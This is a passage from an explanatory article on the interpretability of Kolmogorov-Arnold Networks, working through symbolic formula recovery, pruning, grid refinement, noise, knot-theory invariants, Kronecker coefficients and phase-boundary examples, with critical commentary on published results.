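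Kaur and colleagues cite similar findings from earlier experiments by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others. In those experiments, people could predict a model's output more easily if it had few inputs, but they were no more willing to follow its advice. Showing them too much of the model's workings could overwhelm them and make them worse at noticing its mistakes.

The survey participants had about 44 minutes, a short tutorial and no opportunity to explore the data themselves, so people who work with a model for months may do better. They were also data scientists, who know about log-odds but not necessarily about the subject of the data. A physician, by contrast, would probably find it absurd that asthma protects against pneumonia, but might not suspect that missing values caused a drop at 332. Agarwal and colleagues showed the curves of their intensive-care model to only one doctor, and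 they did so to check the model, not to test how well doctors read the curves.

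## A known formula: from trained network to plot to equation

A formula we already know makes a good first test for a KAN, because we can compare the learned curves with the right answer. Liu and colleagues demonstrate their procedure on the function

f(x, y) = exp(sin(πx) + y²)

The paper's imaginary user, Alice, has samples of x, y and f and wants to find the formula. She doesn't know how large a network it needs, so she starts with a generous one of shape [2,5,1]. Ten curves connect its two inputs to its five hidden nodes, and five more connect those nodes to the output.

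A [2,1,1] network with three curves would be enough. Two curves compute sin(πx) and y², the single hidden node adds them, and the third curve applies the exponential. At x = 0.5 and y = 1, the first two curves both equal 1, so the hidden value is 2 and the output is e² ≈ 7.39. Alice has to get from 15 curves to these three without knowing that a three-curve solution exists.

### Penalties and pruning

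Training on prediction error alone gives a network no reason to leave any curve unused. Liu and colleagues therefore add two penalties. Both depend on the magnitude A of a curve, which is its average distance from zero over the N training samples:

A(φ) = (1/N) Σₛ |φ(xₛ)|

The L1 penalty is the sum of the magnitudes of all curves in a layer. The entropy penalty measures how evenly the layer's total magnitude is spread. If pᵢ is the share of curve i, the entropy is

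S = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

It equals 0 if one curve has the whole total, and log n if n curves have equal shares. Training then minimises

prediction error + λ · Σ (L1 + S), summed over the layers

where λ sets the strength of the penalties.

L1 alone does not discourage duplicates. One curve of magnitude 1 and two identical curves of magnitude 0.5 have the same L1 penalty, but their entropies are 0 and 0.69. Liu and colleagues found that without the entropy term, the trained network contained many duplicate functions. L1 also depends on the scale of the hidden values, which is arbitrary. Halving both inner curves and squeezing the outer curve to half its width halves the first layer's L1 penalty without changing any prediction. The entropy stays the same because it depends only on each curve's share of the total magnitude.

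The penalty is above zero even for the correct network. If x and y are spread evenly from −1 to 1, the sine has a magnitude of 0.64, the parabola 0.33 and the exponential 1.85. The exponential's magnitude is also the network's average output, so shrinking that curve makes the predictions too low. Even the best network trained with these penalties is therefore slightly wrong, and the final round of training has to leave them out.

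Alice next prunes the network. For each hidden node, the software finds the largest magnitude among the incoming curves and the largest among the outgoing ones, and it keeps the node only if both exceed 0.01. Here, one of the five hidden nodes passes, which leaves a [2,1,1] network, although an unlucky random seed can leave a larger one. The fixed threshold is a rule of thumb. It would remove a node with hidden values around 0.005 even if a very steep outgoing curve made those values important, so it helps to check that pruning has not raised the error.

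### From curves to a formula

The three remaining curves look like a wave, a parabola and an exponential. Alice can name them herself or ask the software for suggestions. For each candidate function g, the software fits four constants:

φ(x) ≈ c · g(ax + b) + d

It searches a grid of values for a and b, refines the grid around the best ones, and finds c and d by linear regression.

The constants are necessary because the network can shift and stretch its hidden value. For example, it might learn the inner curves 0.5 sin(πx) + 0.3 and 0.5y², and the outer curve exp(2h − 0.6). At (0.5, 1), the hidden value h is 1.3 instead of 2, but the output is still exp(2.6 − 0.6) = e². The curves have the same shapes as before, and the extra constants cancel when Alice combines them into one formula.

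Once every curve has been matched to a named function, only 12 constants are left, and Alice retrains them on the data. Small errors in the separate fits can matter a lot. If the hidden value is 2.05 instead of 2, the output rises from 7.39 to 7.77. Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues (2026) warn in *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* that a good fit to each curve does not guarantee a good fit for the whole network, and that several named functions may fit the same curve almost equally well.

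In this example, retraining resolves the doubt. The error falls to the limit of the computer's arithmetic, and the software prints

1.0 · exp(1.0y² + 1.0 sin(3.14x))

A wrong formula with adjustable constants can approximate the right one over a limited range, but it is very unlikely to match 1,000 samples to many decimal places. This check requires clean data, because with noisy samples even the true formula leaves an error about as large as the noise, and a wrong formula may do nearly as well.

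### Choices behind the plot

Plotting a curve requires choosing a horizontal range. In the [2,1,1] network, the hidden value runs from −1 to 2 if x and y run from −1 to 1. The spline's grid may extend further, but the curve outside that range has never affected a prediction. Its shape there comes from the starting values and the silu term, and a reader could easily mistake it for something the network has learned.

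Patukuri, Rao and Mallikarjunaiah (2026), in *Neural Network Solvers for Nonlinear ODEs*, avoid this by drawing each curve only over the values its edge receives. They trained small KANs to solve differential equations, including one that describes fluid flow along a wedge. The spline network for this problem has shape [1,5,1]. Its five output curves have different lengths in the plot because the five hidden values cover different ranges.

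Some values within the range may still be rare. In Alice's problem with evenly spread inputs, the exponential gains about 40% of its height above a hidden value of 1.5, but only about 6% of samples fall there, so a few dozen of 1,000 samples determine the steepest part of the curve. The curve can also be less accurate at the ends of its range for other reasons. When Liu and colleagues refined the grid of a [2,1,1] network, its error fell more slowly than their theory predicts because a few samples had much larger errors than the rest. They suspect these errors come from the boundaries.

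A plot can also leave out an input's extreme values. Sestak (2026), in *Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks as Implicit Regularizers*, trained a KAN to classify objects as stars, galaxies or quasars from their brightness in five colour bands and their redshift, a measure of how much their light has been stretched. Each plot varies one input from its 1st to its 99th percentile and holds the others at their averages. It shows how the whole network responds to that input, and the curve could change if the other inputs were held at different values. The network has shape [6,24,12,3], which gives it 468 edge functions, and none of them appears in these plots. One can draw the same kind of plot for an MLP, although Sestak presents the plots as an advantage of KANs.

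The vertical scale also matters. If each curve fills its own small panel, the sine and the parabola look equally tall, although the sine spans 2 units and the parabola only 1. Boura and Konstantopoulos (2025), in *seqKAN*, read a formula off such a diagram for a pendulum whose string gets longer. They identified squares and a cube from the curves' shapes, but noted that the diagram does not show scaling inside the splines. Numbers on both axes would fix this.

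Liu and colleagues instead show a curve's magnitude A by drawing it with an opacity of tanh(3A), which is 3% for a magnitude of 0.01, 29% for 0.1 and 76% for the parabola's 0.33. The sine, at 96%, and the exponential, at almost 100%, look about equally dark, although the exponential is nearly three times as large. Opacity is therefore good for hiding unused curves but poor for comparing large ones.

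A faint curve can still have a large effect if the next layer amplifies it. In Sestak's network, the first-layer curves for redshift had a magnitude of 0.30, ranking redshift fourth among the six inputs, well behind the ultraviolet band at 0.72. But when Sestak trained a network without redshift, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 77.3%.

Patukuri and colleagues also print the name of the best-fitting function beside each curve, together with the quality of the fit. They tried eight functions, including powers, an exponential and a sine, and measured the fit by

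R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the fit) / (variance of the curve)

An R² of 1 is a perfect fit. Across their five equations, between 65% and 95% of the curves had an R² above 0.99. The rest were nearly constant, and R² can make the fit to such a curve look worse than it is. If a curve varies by only 0.001 and the fit is off by 0.0005, R² is 0.75. A curve that varies by 1 with an error of 0.05 has an R² of 0.9975, although its error is 100 times larger. Readers need to see the size of the error as well as R². A high R² also doesn't mean that the named function is part of a true formula. The equation for the wedge has no closed-form solution, so the names in its plot can only describe the shapes of the curves.

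### When no formula is available

Liu and colleagues also replaced the sine in Alice's problem with a function that their library did not contain:

f(x, y) = exp(J₀(20x) + y²)

J₀ is a Bessel function, which appears in the mathematics of vibrating drums. It looks like a wave whose swings get smaller farther from zero. Programs that search directly for formulas cannot find it unless someone supplies it in advance. The KAN learned it numerically, as a very wiggly curve.

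Alice can still use this curve. The network shows her that x and y contribute separately to a sum, and that the exponential comes afterwards. An accurate plot would show a height of 1 at x = 0, a fall to about −0.40 near x = 0.19, and six zero crossings between 0 and 1. She can predict outputs by reading heights from the plots. At x = 0 and y = 1, for example, the sum is again 2 and the output is e². If she later suspects a Bessel function, she can compare the zero crossings with published tables and add J₀ to the library. Without the name, she has no reliable way to predict values outside the plotted range.

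The same approach works for some functions that do not split up so neatly. The Bessel function, treated as a function of both its order and its argument, has no obvious expression as sums of one-variable curves. Liu and colleagues nevertheless found a [2,2,1] network that approximates it with a typical error of 0.005. Six one-dimensional tables, one for each curve in the network, can then replace a two-dimensional table of the function's values. The curves are useful for calculation even without a mathematical interpretation.

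### How fine the grid should be

The curve J₀(20x) needs a fine grid because one full wave is only about 0.31 wide. With five intervals between −1 and 1, each interval is 0.4 wide and contains more than a full wave, which a single cubic piece cannot fit accurately. The sine and the parabola need far fewer intervals.

Liu and colleagues usually start with a coarse grid and refine it during training. Each time, the software fits a spline with more intervals to the existing curve and continues training from there. In their refinement experiment, which used 1,000 samples of Alice's formula, the [2,5,1] network began to overfit beyond about 50 intervals.

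The network overfitted even though the data contained no noise. With 50 intervals, each piece of an input curve covers about 20 samples. With 1,000 intervals, it covers about one, so the curve's shape between samples is poorly constrained. Errors in the five hidden nodes can also cancel at the training samples but not elsewhere. A [2,1,1] network reached a lower error on new samples, and its error began to rise only at a finer grid. With G intervals, it has about 3G coefficients instead of 15G, so it has as many coefficients as there are training samples (1,000) at G ≈ 333 rather than 67. Pruning before refining the grid therefore makes the network easier to read and more accurate.

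A grid that is too coarse can also make the plots hard to read. Liu and colleagues observed that when each curve is too inflexible, the network tends to combine several curves where one more flexible curve would be enough. A reader would then have to add them up to recognise the sine.

Refining the grid can cause damage that a plot does not show. When Patukuri and colleagues first moved their trained curves to finer grids in the usual way, the outputs barely changed. But their training loss depends on derivatives, and it jumped by 31 orders of magnitude for the equation with a fourth derivative. They avoided this jump by keeping all the old grid points and dividing the intervals between them, which reproduces the old curve exactly. Going from 3 to 48 intervals then reduced the error about 300-fold on the simplest equation. It did not reduce the error on the fourth-order equation, because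 the first training steps on the finer grid disturbed the derivatives again.

### Noisy data

Alice's problem is unusually easy because a small network can represent the formula exactly, the library contains all three functions, and the samples are free of noise. In *Reduced Effectiveness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks on Functions with Noise*, Shen, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained the same [2,5,1] network on 3,000 samples of the same function, but added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the outputs. The typical error on test data rose from 0.0055 to 0.032.

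Shen and colleagues conclude that KANs are vulnerable to noise, but the result is roughly what one would expect from any flexible model. In ordinary curve fitting, noise causes a typical error of about

noise × √(coefficients / samples)

With five intervals, the network has 120 coefficients, so the predicted error is 0.2 × √(120/3,000) = 0.04. The measured error is slightly lower, at a sixth of the noise. The formula also explains why Shen and colleagues found that the error falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of data. They also tried smoothing the samples before training, but this helped only when the noise was about as strong as the signal or stronger. Otherwise, it blurred the function more than it reduced the noise.

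Fine grids are much less accurate when the data are noisy. At 50 intervals, near the best setting for clean data, the 15 splines have 795 coefficients. With 1,000 samples and noise of 0.2, the same estimate gives an error of 0.18, so the network would reproduce most of the noise. A pruned [2,1,1] network on five intervals would have 24 coefficients and an error of about 0.03.

The best grid size, G, balances two errors. For a function with smoothness r, the squared error from a coarse grid shrinks like G^(−2r), while the squared error from noise grows like G/n, where n is the number of samples. The two balance when G is proportional to n^(1/(2r+1)). For a function smooth enough to benefit fully from cubic splines, r is 4, so it takes about 500 times as much data to justify doubling the grid. Since r is unknown in practice, *On the Rate of Convergence of Kolmogorov-Arnold Network Regression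 Estimators* (2025) proposes fitting networks with 1, 2, 4, 8 and more interior grid points and using the data to choose between them, with a penalty for finer grids. It proves that this is nearly as accurate as knowing r. The guarantee covers only the network's output, and the individual curves may not converge even when the output does.

Sestak tested the effect of noisy inputs by adding noise to the test data after training, at one fifth of the strength of the signal. The KAN classified 85.7% of objects correctly, compared with 76.6% for an ordinary MLP. But an MLP trained with a penalty on large weights, chosen so that its accuracy on clean data was close to the KAN's, reached 86.2%. Results on a second astronomical catalogue were similar. The KAN's advantage therefore seems to come from its smoothness, which other networks can match. Because the noise was added only after training, the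 experiment does not test whether noise during training would have distorted the KAN's curves.

*KAN-SR* (Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez, 2025) measured how often its method finds the right formula on a benchmark of physics equations. The method extends the standard procedure. It can multiply curves as well as add them, tries simple formulas first, and splits a problem into smaller ones where possible. The table gives the share of equations it recovered, with noise as a percentage of the signal's typical size.

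| Noise | Easy equations | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 60% | 12% |
| 0.1% | 80% | 45% | 8% |
| 1% | 76.7% | 45% | 8% |
| 10% | 53.3% | 25% | 4% |

Noise of only 0.1% noticeably reduced the recovery rate, probably because a slightly wrong formula can then fit the data as well as the right one. The method recovered few of the hard equations even from clean data, which shows how much it depends on a compact form. Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez used only single-layer networks in these tests. They write that larger networks can represent more formulas but are harder to turn into equations, and that their method often fails if the solution lies outside its library and the structures it searches.

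A formula can also fit well and lack a real effect. Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez simulated a fermentation in which microbes, at concentration X, feed on a nutrient, at concentration S. They added 2% noise, used another neural network to estimate the growth rates, and fitted a formula to these:

- True growth rate: 30.87XS / ((X + 121.87)(S + 105.4))
- Recovered growth rate: 0.25XS / (S + 103.51)

The recovered formula lacks the factor X + 121.87, which slows growth when microbes are crowded, but its predictions were still close to the test data. The simulation's settings keep X from rising much above 7, so the missing factor changes the growth rate by only about 5%. Dividing 30.87 by 121.87 gives 0.253, almost exactly the constant in the recovered formula. The data contained little evidence of crowding, and the formula would overestimate growth in a much denser culture.

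In *Discovering the Gell-Mann-Okubo Formula with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied the procedure to a family of particles whose masses increase in nearly equal steps. They trained the KAN on masses with noise drawn from the experimental uncertainties, leaving out the heaviest particle, the omega. The KAN found a straight line that accurately predicted the omega's mass. This is a fairly weak test, because the noise was at most about 2% of a step and the training data contained only three distinct kinds of particle.

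The researchers also looked for a longer formula that uses two properties of each particle, its hypercharge Y and its isospin I. Starting from the network's output, they rearranged the terms by hand to resemble the known physical law:

- Network's formula, expanded: M = −8.67Y² − 174.21Y + 20.66I² + 6.65I + 1358.48
- After rearrangement: M = −90.51Y² − 672.27Y + 348.03·I(I + 1) + 689.73

The coefficient of Y is almost four times larger in the second formula, yet both formulas give practically the same mass for every particle in the family. This is another case of concurvity, since Y always equals 2I − 2 in these data. He and colleagues chose the second formula because they knew what the law should look like. The masses alone gave them no reason to prefer it.

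## Knot theory: which variables matter

Liu and colleagues also tried KANs on a research problem in knot theory, where an earlier neural network had helped people find a formula. Their KAN has 17 inputs, and its curves were meant to show which of them matter.

### Knots and the signature

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space, like a tangled rope with its ends joined. Two knots are equivalent if one can turn into the other without cutting. An invariant is a quantity that is the same for equivalent knots, so knots with different values are not equivalent. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) compares invariants to fingerprints, although many different knots can share one value.

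The signature is an algebraic invariant. It is computed from a surface whose edge is the knot, using a square table of numbers, the Seifert matrix V, that records how loops on the surface wind around each other. *On the Learnability of Knot Invariants* (2025) explains that the knot's signature is the signature of the matrix V + Vᵀ, where Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns swapped. A matrix's signature here is its number of positive eigenvalues minus its number of negative ones. For the trefoil, the simplest knot, V + Vᵀ can have the rows (−2, 1) and (1, −2). Its eigenvalues are −1 and −3, so the signature is −2. The signature of a knot is always even.

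Other invariants come from geometry. Most knots are hyperbolic, meaning the space around them has a natural curved geometry with definite lengths and volumes. A tube-shaped region around the knot is called the cusp. Its boundary is a flat doughnut surface, which becomes a parallelogram when cut open. One side of the parallelogram runs along the knot, and its length is the longitudinal translation λ. The other side runs once around the tube and is described by a complex number, the meridional translation μ = μᵣ + iμᵢ. When the first side is drawn horizontally, μᵣ is how far the second side leans right or left, and μᵢ is the parallelogram's height.

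### From attribution to a theorem

Davies, Veličković and colleagues suspected that a knot's geometry contains information about its signature. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021), they trained an MLP to predict the signature from geometric invariants. It was right for 78% of new knots, compared with a baseline of 25%, and was never off by more than 2.

The researchers then used gradient attribution to find out which inputs the network was sensitive to. For each input xᵢ they calculated

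rᵢ = average over all knots of |∂L/∂xᵢ|

where L is the prediction error on one knot. A large rᵢ means that a small change in xᵢ changes the error a lot. Three inputs stood out: λ, μᵣ and μᵢ. A new network with only these three was about as accurate as the first.

The mathematicians knew that these numbers describe a parallelogram, and they combined them into a new quantity, the natural slope:

slope = Re(λ/μ) = λμᵣ / (μᵣ² + μᵢ²)

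The slope is 0 for a rectangle and grows as the parallelogram leans. The signature is roughly half the slope, and a linear model using only the slope also reached 78%.

The companion paper by Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, gives examples. The stevedore knot has λ = 3.93 and μ = 0.72 + 1.02i, so its slope is 1.83. Half of that is 0.91, and the nearest even number is 0, which is the knot's signature. A larger knot, 12a52, has λ = 27.72 and μ = −1.28 + 0.51i. Half its slope is −9.3, and the nearest even number is −10, but the signature is −8.

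The researchers first conjectured that the gap between the slope and twice the signature is at most a constant times the knot's volume, plus another constant. Several large datasets supported this. They then generated about 36,000 knots of a special kind and found counterexamples among them. The theorem they eventually proved is weaker:

|2 · signature − slope| ≤ c · volume / r³

Here c is a constant and r is the injectivity radius, the largest radius at which a ball centred anywhere outside the cusp does not overlap itself. A scatter plot of the signature against μᵣ similarly misled them into conjecturing that the two always have the same sign when the signature is large relative to the square root of the volume. They later constructed a counterexample.

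*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) points out that the network plays no part in justifying the theorem, so people can accept the proof without understanding or trusting the network. In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, Davis (2021) argues that the network also played a small part in the discovery. It showed that three particular inputs largely predict the signature, and people did the rest. Davis thinks conventional statistics would probably have been enough, since there were only about a dozen inputs and the formula was so simple.

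### A network with 31 curves

Liu and colleagues trained a KAN to predict a knot's signature, out of 14 possible values, from 17 other invariants. The network has shape [17,1,14], so 17 curves lead to a single hidden node and 14 more turn that node's value into a score for each signature. Each curve is a cubic spline with three intervals and therefore 6 coefficients, for a total of 186 across the 31 curves. Each curve also has two extra weights, which brings the total to 248 parameters, though Liu and colleagues give a round figure of 200. The network was right for 81.6% of test knots. They compared this with 78.0% for DeepMind's MLP, which they said had about 300,000 parameters.

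This comparison did not hold up, though it suggested that KANs were more accurate and more than a thousand times smaller. Soon after the paper appeared, SHI-Labs at Georgia Tech reran DeepMind's code with smaller MLPs and published the results as *CompactNet* (2024). The MLPs in the table below differ only in their hidden layers and training.

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's MLP, as first reported | 190,214 | 78% |
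| The same MLP, retrained | 190,214 | 81.38% |
| MLP, two hidden layers of 50 nodes | 4,164 | 87.15% |
| KAN | about 200 | 81.6% |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 3 nodes | 110 | 82.42% |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 2 nodes | 78 | 80.85% |

Liu and colleagues added a note to their paper saying that the Georgia Tech group had reached 80% with a 60-parameter MLP. The KAN's small size therefore shows that the problem is easy, as Davis had suspected, not that learned curves are especially efficient. Retraining the original MLP also closed almost all of the accuracy gap. Phan, Clayton and colleagues (2026), in *Projected Neural Additive Models as Universal Approximators*, suspect that DeepMind's network had stopped training too early. *Singularity Formation* (Wang, 2026), a thesis by one of the KAN paper's authors, still repeats the old comparison of 78% with 81.6% and doesn't mention the small MLPs.

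The remaining argument for the KAN is that its curves are easy to read. In Liu and colleagues' plot, where opacity indicates magnitude, the curve for μᵣ was dark, those for μᵢ and λ were faint, and the other 14 were almost invisible. All 17 curves add up to one hidden value, so the next layer cannot amplify a faint curve more than a dark one. A [3,1,14] network with only the three visible inputs reached 78.2% accuracy, so the other 14 inputs together added about three percentage points.

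### The real part or the imaginary part

Liu and colleagues reported that DeepMind's attribution had ranked μᵢ as the most important input, whereas the KAN ranked μᵣ first. They suggested that subtle differences between the algorithms might explain this, and trained networks on one input at a time to investigate. Accuracy was 65.0% with μᵣ alone and 43.8% with μᵢ alone.

This shows which of the two better predicts the signature on its own. The result makes geometric sense, because the sign of μᵣ determines the sign of the slope, while μᵢ affects only its size. The test used newly trained networks, so it does not show which input DeepMind's MLP relied on. It also does not measure how much each input adds once the others are known.

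The two rankings may not conflict, because attribution measures the effect of a tiny change in an input, while a curve's magnitude measures its average contribution over all the knots. For the stevedore knot, a small increase in μᵣ raises the slope at a rate of 0.8 per unit, and a small increase in μᵢ lowers it at a rate of 2.4. By attribution, μᵢ matters three times as much as μᵣ, yet reversing the sign of μᵣ would reverse the slope. When μᵣ and μᵢ are equal, a tiny change in μᵣ has no effect on the slope.

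There is also a redundancy among the inputs. One of the 17 is the volume of the cusp, which is half the area of the parallelogram, or V = ½λμᵢ. Taking logarithms gives

log λ + log μᵢ − log V = log 2

for every knot. This is an exact case of concurvity. Adding the same multiple of log λ, log μᵢ and −log V to the curves for λ, μᵢ and V changes the hidden value only by a constant, which the 14 output curves can absorb. The curve for μᵢ could therefore be faint in one network and dark in another that makes identical predictions. The training penalties favour versions with few large curves, but that is a convention. The real part does not appear in the identity, so its high rank is more secure.

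Other evidence favours μᵣ. In their companion paper, Davies and colleagues say that μᵣ had the strongest correlation with the signature among the quantities they plotted, and that this relationship led them to the slope. Phan and colleagues used a model that forms weighted sums of the inputs and then applies a one-variable function to each sum. It ranked μᵣ first and λ second in all ten runs, and μᵢ third in seven.

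*CVKAN* (Wolff, Eilers and Jiang, 2025) avoids the question by using a KAN whose edge functions take and return complex numbers, so that μ is a single input. μ and λ were the two most relevant inputs. Keeping only three inputs lowered accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. The drawback is that these functions can't be drawn as curves, so Wolff and colleagues plot each one as a coloured surface, where height shows the size of the output and colour shows its angle.

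### Six formulas for the signature

Liu and colleagues next asked whether a KAN could find the slope formula itself. They trained small networks on the three important inputs, this time to predict the signature as a number, then replaced the learned curves with named functions.

| | Formula | Origin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | λμᵣ / (μᵣ² + μᵢ²) | mathematicians | 83.1% |
| B | a sine, an absolute value and an exponential, added together | [3,1] KAN | 62.6% |
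| C | a tangent of nested exponentials | [3,1,1] KAN | 71.9% |
| D | nested exponentials, sine, tangent and arctangent | [3,2,1] KAN | 84.0% |
| E | 4.76λμᵣ / (3.09μᵢ + 6.05μᵣ² + 3.54μᵢ²) | [3,2,1] KAN, assuming a ratio of polynomials | 82.8% |
| F | a ratio containing only μᵣ and λ | two [3,1] KANs, one divided by the other | 77.8% |

Formula A is the slope, which scored 78% in the linear model of Davies and colleagues. The two groups presumably used different data or converted the slope into a signature differently, so the accuracies in the table are best compared only with each other.

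Formula D is slightly more accurate than the slope, but it contains about 25 fitted constants, and nobody could learn any geometry from it. Yet its values agree closely with those of formula A, with an R² of 0.997. The network had learned something very close to the slope, but this was hard to see after the translation into named functions. A KAN has to build division out of sums and curves, and the software then names each curve separately, so a simple fraction becomes a long nested expression.

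Liu and colleagues got formula E by assuming that the answer was a ratio of two polynomials and fitting this form to the trained network. The result resembles formula A. Its denominator has an extra term in μᵢ, but when μᵢ is near 1.2, the two terms containing μᵢ add up to about 6.05μᵢ², which makes E almost exactly proportional to A. This result depended largely on the assumed form, and Liu and colleagues already knew the slope formula when they chose it. A mathematician without that knowledge would have had formula D but no particular reason to try a ratio of polynomials.

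They also assumed a division for formula F, but without specifying polynomials. They trained one KAN for the numerator and another for the denominator. The result was

F = (2.94 − 2.92(1 − 0.10μᵣ)²) / (0.32(0.18 − μᵣ)² + 5.36(1 − 0.04λ)² + 0.50)

The numerator expands to 0.02 + 0.58μᵣ − 0.03μᵣ², which is nearly proportional to μᵣ when μᵣ is small. Up to λ = 25, the denominator shrinks as λ increases. So F, like the slope, has roughly the sign of μᵣ and grows with λ. Above 25, the denominator increases and F gets smaller, while the slope keeps growing. Neither network used μᵢ, although it was available. Liu and colleagues cite this as further evidence that μᵣ matters more, and it does show that a formula can be fairly accurate without μᵢ. But the theorem is about the slope, which depends on both μᵣ and μᵢ, and nothing in F suggests the parallelogram that led the mathematicians to their proof.

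### Searching without a target

The DeepMind group had to decide in advance to predict the signature. Liu and colleagues wanted a method that finds relations among the variables without choosing a target first. They treated the signature as an eighteenth input and trained an [18,1,1] network to tell real knots from fake ones. To make the fakes, they shuffled each column of the data separately, which preserves the distribution of every invariant but destroys the relations between them.

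They fixed the last curve as a narrow bell shape that equals 1 at zero and falls quickly to 0 on either side. The network can therefore recognise real knots only by learning 18 curves whose sum is close to zero for them and not for the fakes:

g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g₁₈(x₁₈) ≈ 0

This amounts to a deliberate search for concurvity.

A single network finds one relation at most, and the random seed influences which one. Liu and colleagues trained 200 networks, using 100 seeds and two penalty strengths, and sorted them into three groups:

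- The first group links the signature with μᵣ and λ, as the supervised networks had done.
- The second links the cusp volume with the two translations through three curves that look like logarithms.
- The third links the length of a short closed path, called a geodesic, with the injectivity radius. Their curves have the same shape with opposite signs. The researchers plotted the two quantities against each other and recognised a known inequality.

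Liu and colleagues write the second relation as V = μᵣλ and say that it is true by definition, but the geometry above gives V = ½λμᵢ. The real part can also be negative, and then it has no logarithm. This looks like a labelling mistake. It probably does not affect the signature study, because the slope formula works only with μᵣ in the numerator. But it shows that someone still has to check a relation read off a plot, even if it seems familiar.

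All three relations were already known, and Liu and colleagues say they discovered nothing new. Wang says the same in 2026. The method is also limited to relations that are sums of one-variable functions. The link between slope and signature does not have this form, so the method can only approximate it. Liu and colleagues expect deeper networks to find more relations, but those networks would also be harder to read.

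### A single curve for Kronecker coefficients

Butbaia, Lee and Ruehle (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Kronecker Coefficients*, applied KANs to an unsolved algebra problem. Ruehle also co-wrote the KAN paper. Kronecker coefficients are whole numbers that describe how certain combinations of symmetries break up into simpler ones. Each coefficient is determined by three partitions of a number n, where a partition is a way of writing n as a sum, such as 6 = 3 + 2 + 1. Mathematicians have looked for a counting rule for these coefficients since 1938. Even deciding whether one is zero is NP-hard, so no efficient method that always works is known or expected.

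The researchers first gave their networks the three partitions as lists of numbers. As with the knots, the two ways of ranking inputs gave different results. Gradient attribution on an MLP picked out the first few and last few entries of each partition, while the KAN relied mostly on the first half. The entries of a partition must sum to n, so either set largely determines the rest. Classifiers trained on either set were about equally accurate.

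They then reduced each case to one number, b, by adding the b-loadings of its three partitions. The b-loading is a score from 0 to 100 that Lee had earlier assigned to every partition, and it is high for partitions that differ a lot from most others. For n = 6, the partitions 6 and 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 score 100, and 3 + 2 + 1 scores 0. The researchers used b as the input to a [1,1] KAN, which consists of a single curve. The network predicts a non-zero coefficient wherever the curve is above zero.

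For every n from 6 to 14, the curve fell steadily over a wide range and crossed zero once, near the mean of b. The coefficient is therefore probably non-zero if b is below average. For n = 14, this rule is right in 83% of cases, compared with 67% for always answering "non-zero".

Only the crossing point matters for this decision, so very different curves can express the same rule. Logistic regression, which uses a straight line, was about as accurate as the KAN. Symbolic regression on another network produced a nested formula of cosines, a sine and logarithms, which also reached about 83% accuracy. For n = 14, the mean is 72, logistic regression put the boundary at 85, and the best boundary was near 80. The mean may therefore be only a convenient approximation to the true boundary. Butbaia and colleagues leave open why the mean works.

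Any rule that sets a boundary on b can be right at most about 85% of the time, because b discards most of the information in the partitions. The researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on the full partitions. These were right more than 99% of the time, but how they decide is unknown.

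## Physics: recovering phase boundaries

Liu and colleagues also tested KANs on predicting whether an electron can move freely through a material. They wanted to read off a formula for the boundary between the two cases. As with the Kronecker coefficients, only the place where the output crosses zero affects the answer. This time theorists had already derived the exact boundary, so we can check each formula against it.

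### Localized and extended states

Quantum mechanics describes an electron in a chain of atoms by a wave function, which assigns a number ψₙ to each site n. The probability of finding the electron at site n is |ψₙ|². In an extended state, this probability is spread over the whole chain and the electron can carry a current. In a localized state, it is concentrated on a few sites and the electron stays near them. Disorder in a material can cause localization. In three dimensions, a critical energy called the mobility edge separates localized states from extended ones, which helps explain why some materials conduct electricity and others don't.

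In a one-dimensional chain, even slight random disorder localizes every state. But a chain can have a mobility edge if its site energies follow a regular wave whose period never lines up with the spacing of the atoms. Liu and colleagues chose three models of this kind. They computed the energies and wave functions numerically and measured how widely each state spreads by its fractal dimension

D = −log(Σₙ |ψₙ|⁴) / log N

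where N is the number of sites. If an electron is spread evenly over 1,000 sites, the sum is 1,000 × 0.001² = 0.001 and D is 1. If it sits on a single site, the sum is 1 and D is 0. An electron spread evenly over ten of the 1,000 sites has a D of 1/3. States near the mobility edge can have such intermediate values in a finite chain, so their labels are uncertain, and even the exact formula misclassifies some of them.

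For each model, the network learns a function g of the energy E and the model's other parameters. A sigmoid, also the final function in the pneumonia model, converts g into a probability, and the boundary lies where g = 0. The labels therefore constrain the sign of g strongly but its shape only weakly. An earlier toy example was easier in this respect. Its target, tanh(5(x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ + x₃⁴ − 1)), jumps from about −1 to 1 like a phase transition but has exact intermediate values near the jump. The KAN learned both the fourth powers and the tanh.

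### One curve for the mosaic model

In the mosaic model, the wave affects only every κ-th site, where κ is a whole number, and its strength is λ. A state with energy E is localized if λ exceeds a threshold that depends on E. The imaginary user Alice starts with a KAN that has two inputs, λ and E. She sets the output function to a sigmoid because this is a yes/no question. She also makes the curve for λ a straight line, since she only needs to know the threshold at each energy. This leaves

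g = λ − h(E)

with a single curve, h, to learn. The curve is the phase boundary itself, so she can read the threshold for any energy directly from the plot. Liu and colleagues found that it matched the known boundary well.

The plot is easy to read because Alice supplied almost all the structure. Her straight line also assumes that each energy has only one threshold. If states became localized and then extended again as λ increased, no choice of h could represent the boundary.

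### Cleaning up a formula

The generalized Aubry-André model has a second parameter, α, which changes the shape of the wave. Its mobility edge is

αE + 2λ − 2 = 0

Alice trains a [4,2,1,1] KAN on randomly chosen values of α, λ and the wave's starting phase φ, together with the resulting energies. It classifies 98.7% of states correctly. The network ignores φ, which is correct, and almost all the other curves look like straight lines or parabolas. She therefore allows only these two shapes in symbolic fitting, and gets a formula with an accuracy of 99.0%:

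1.52E² + 21.06αE + 0.66E + 3.55α² + 0.91α + 45.13λ − 54.45 = 0

Multiplying g by a positive constant doesn't move the boundary, so we can divide by 22.57 to give λ the same coefficient as in the true equation:

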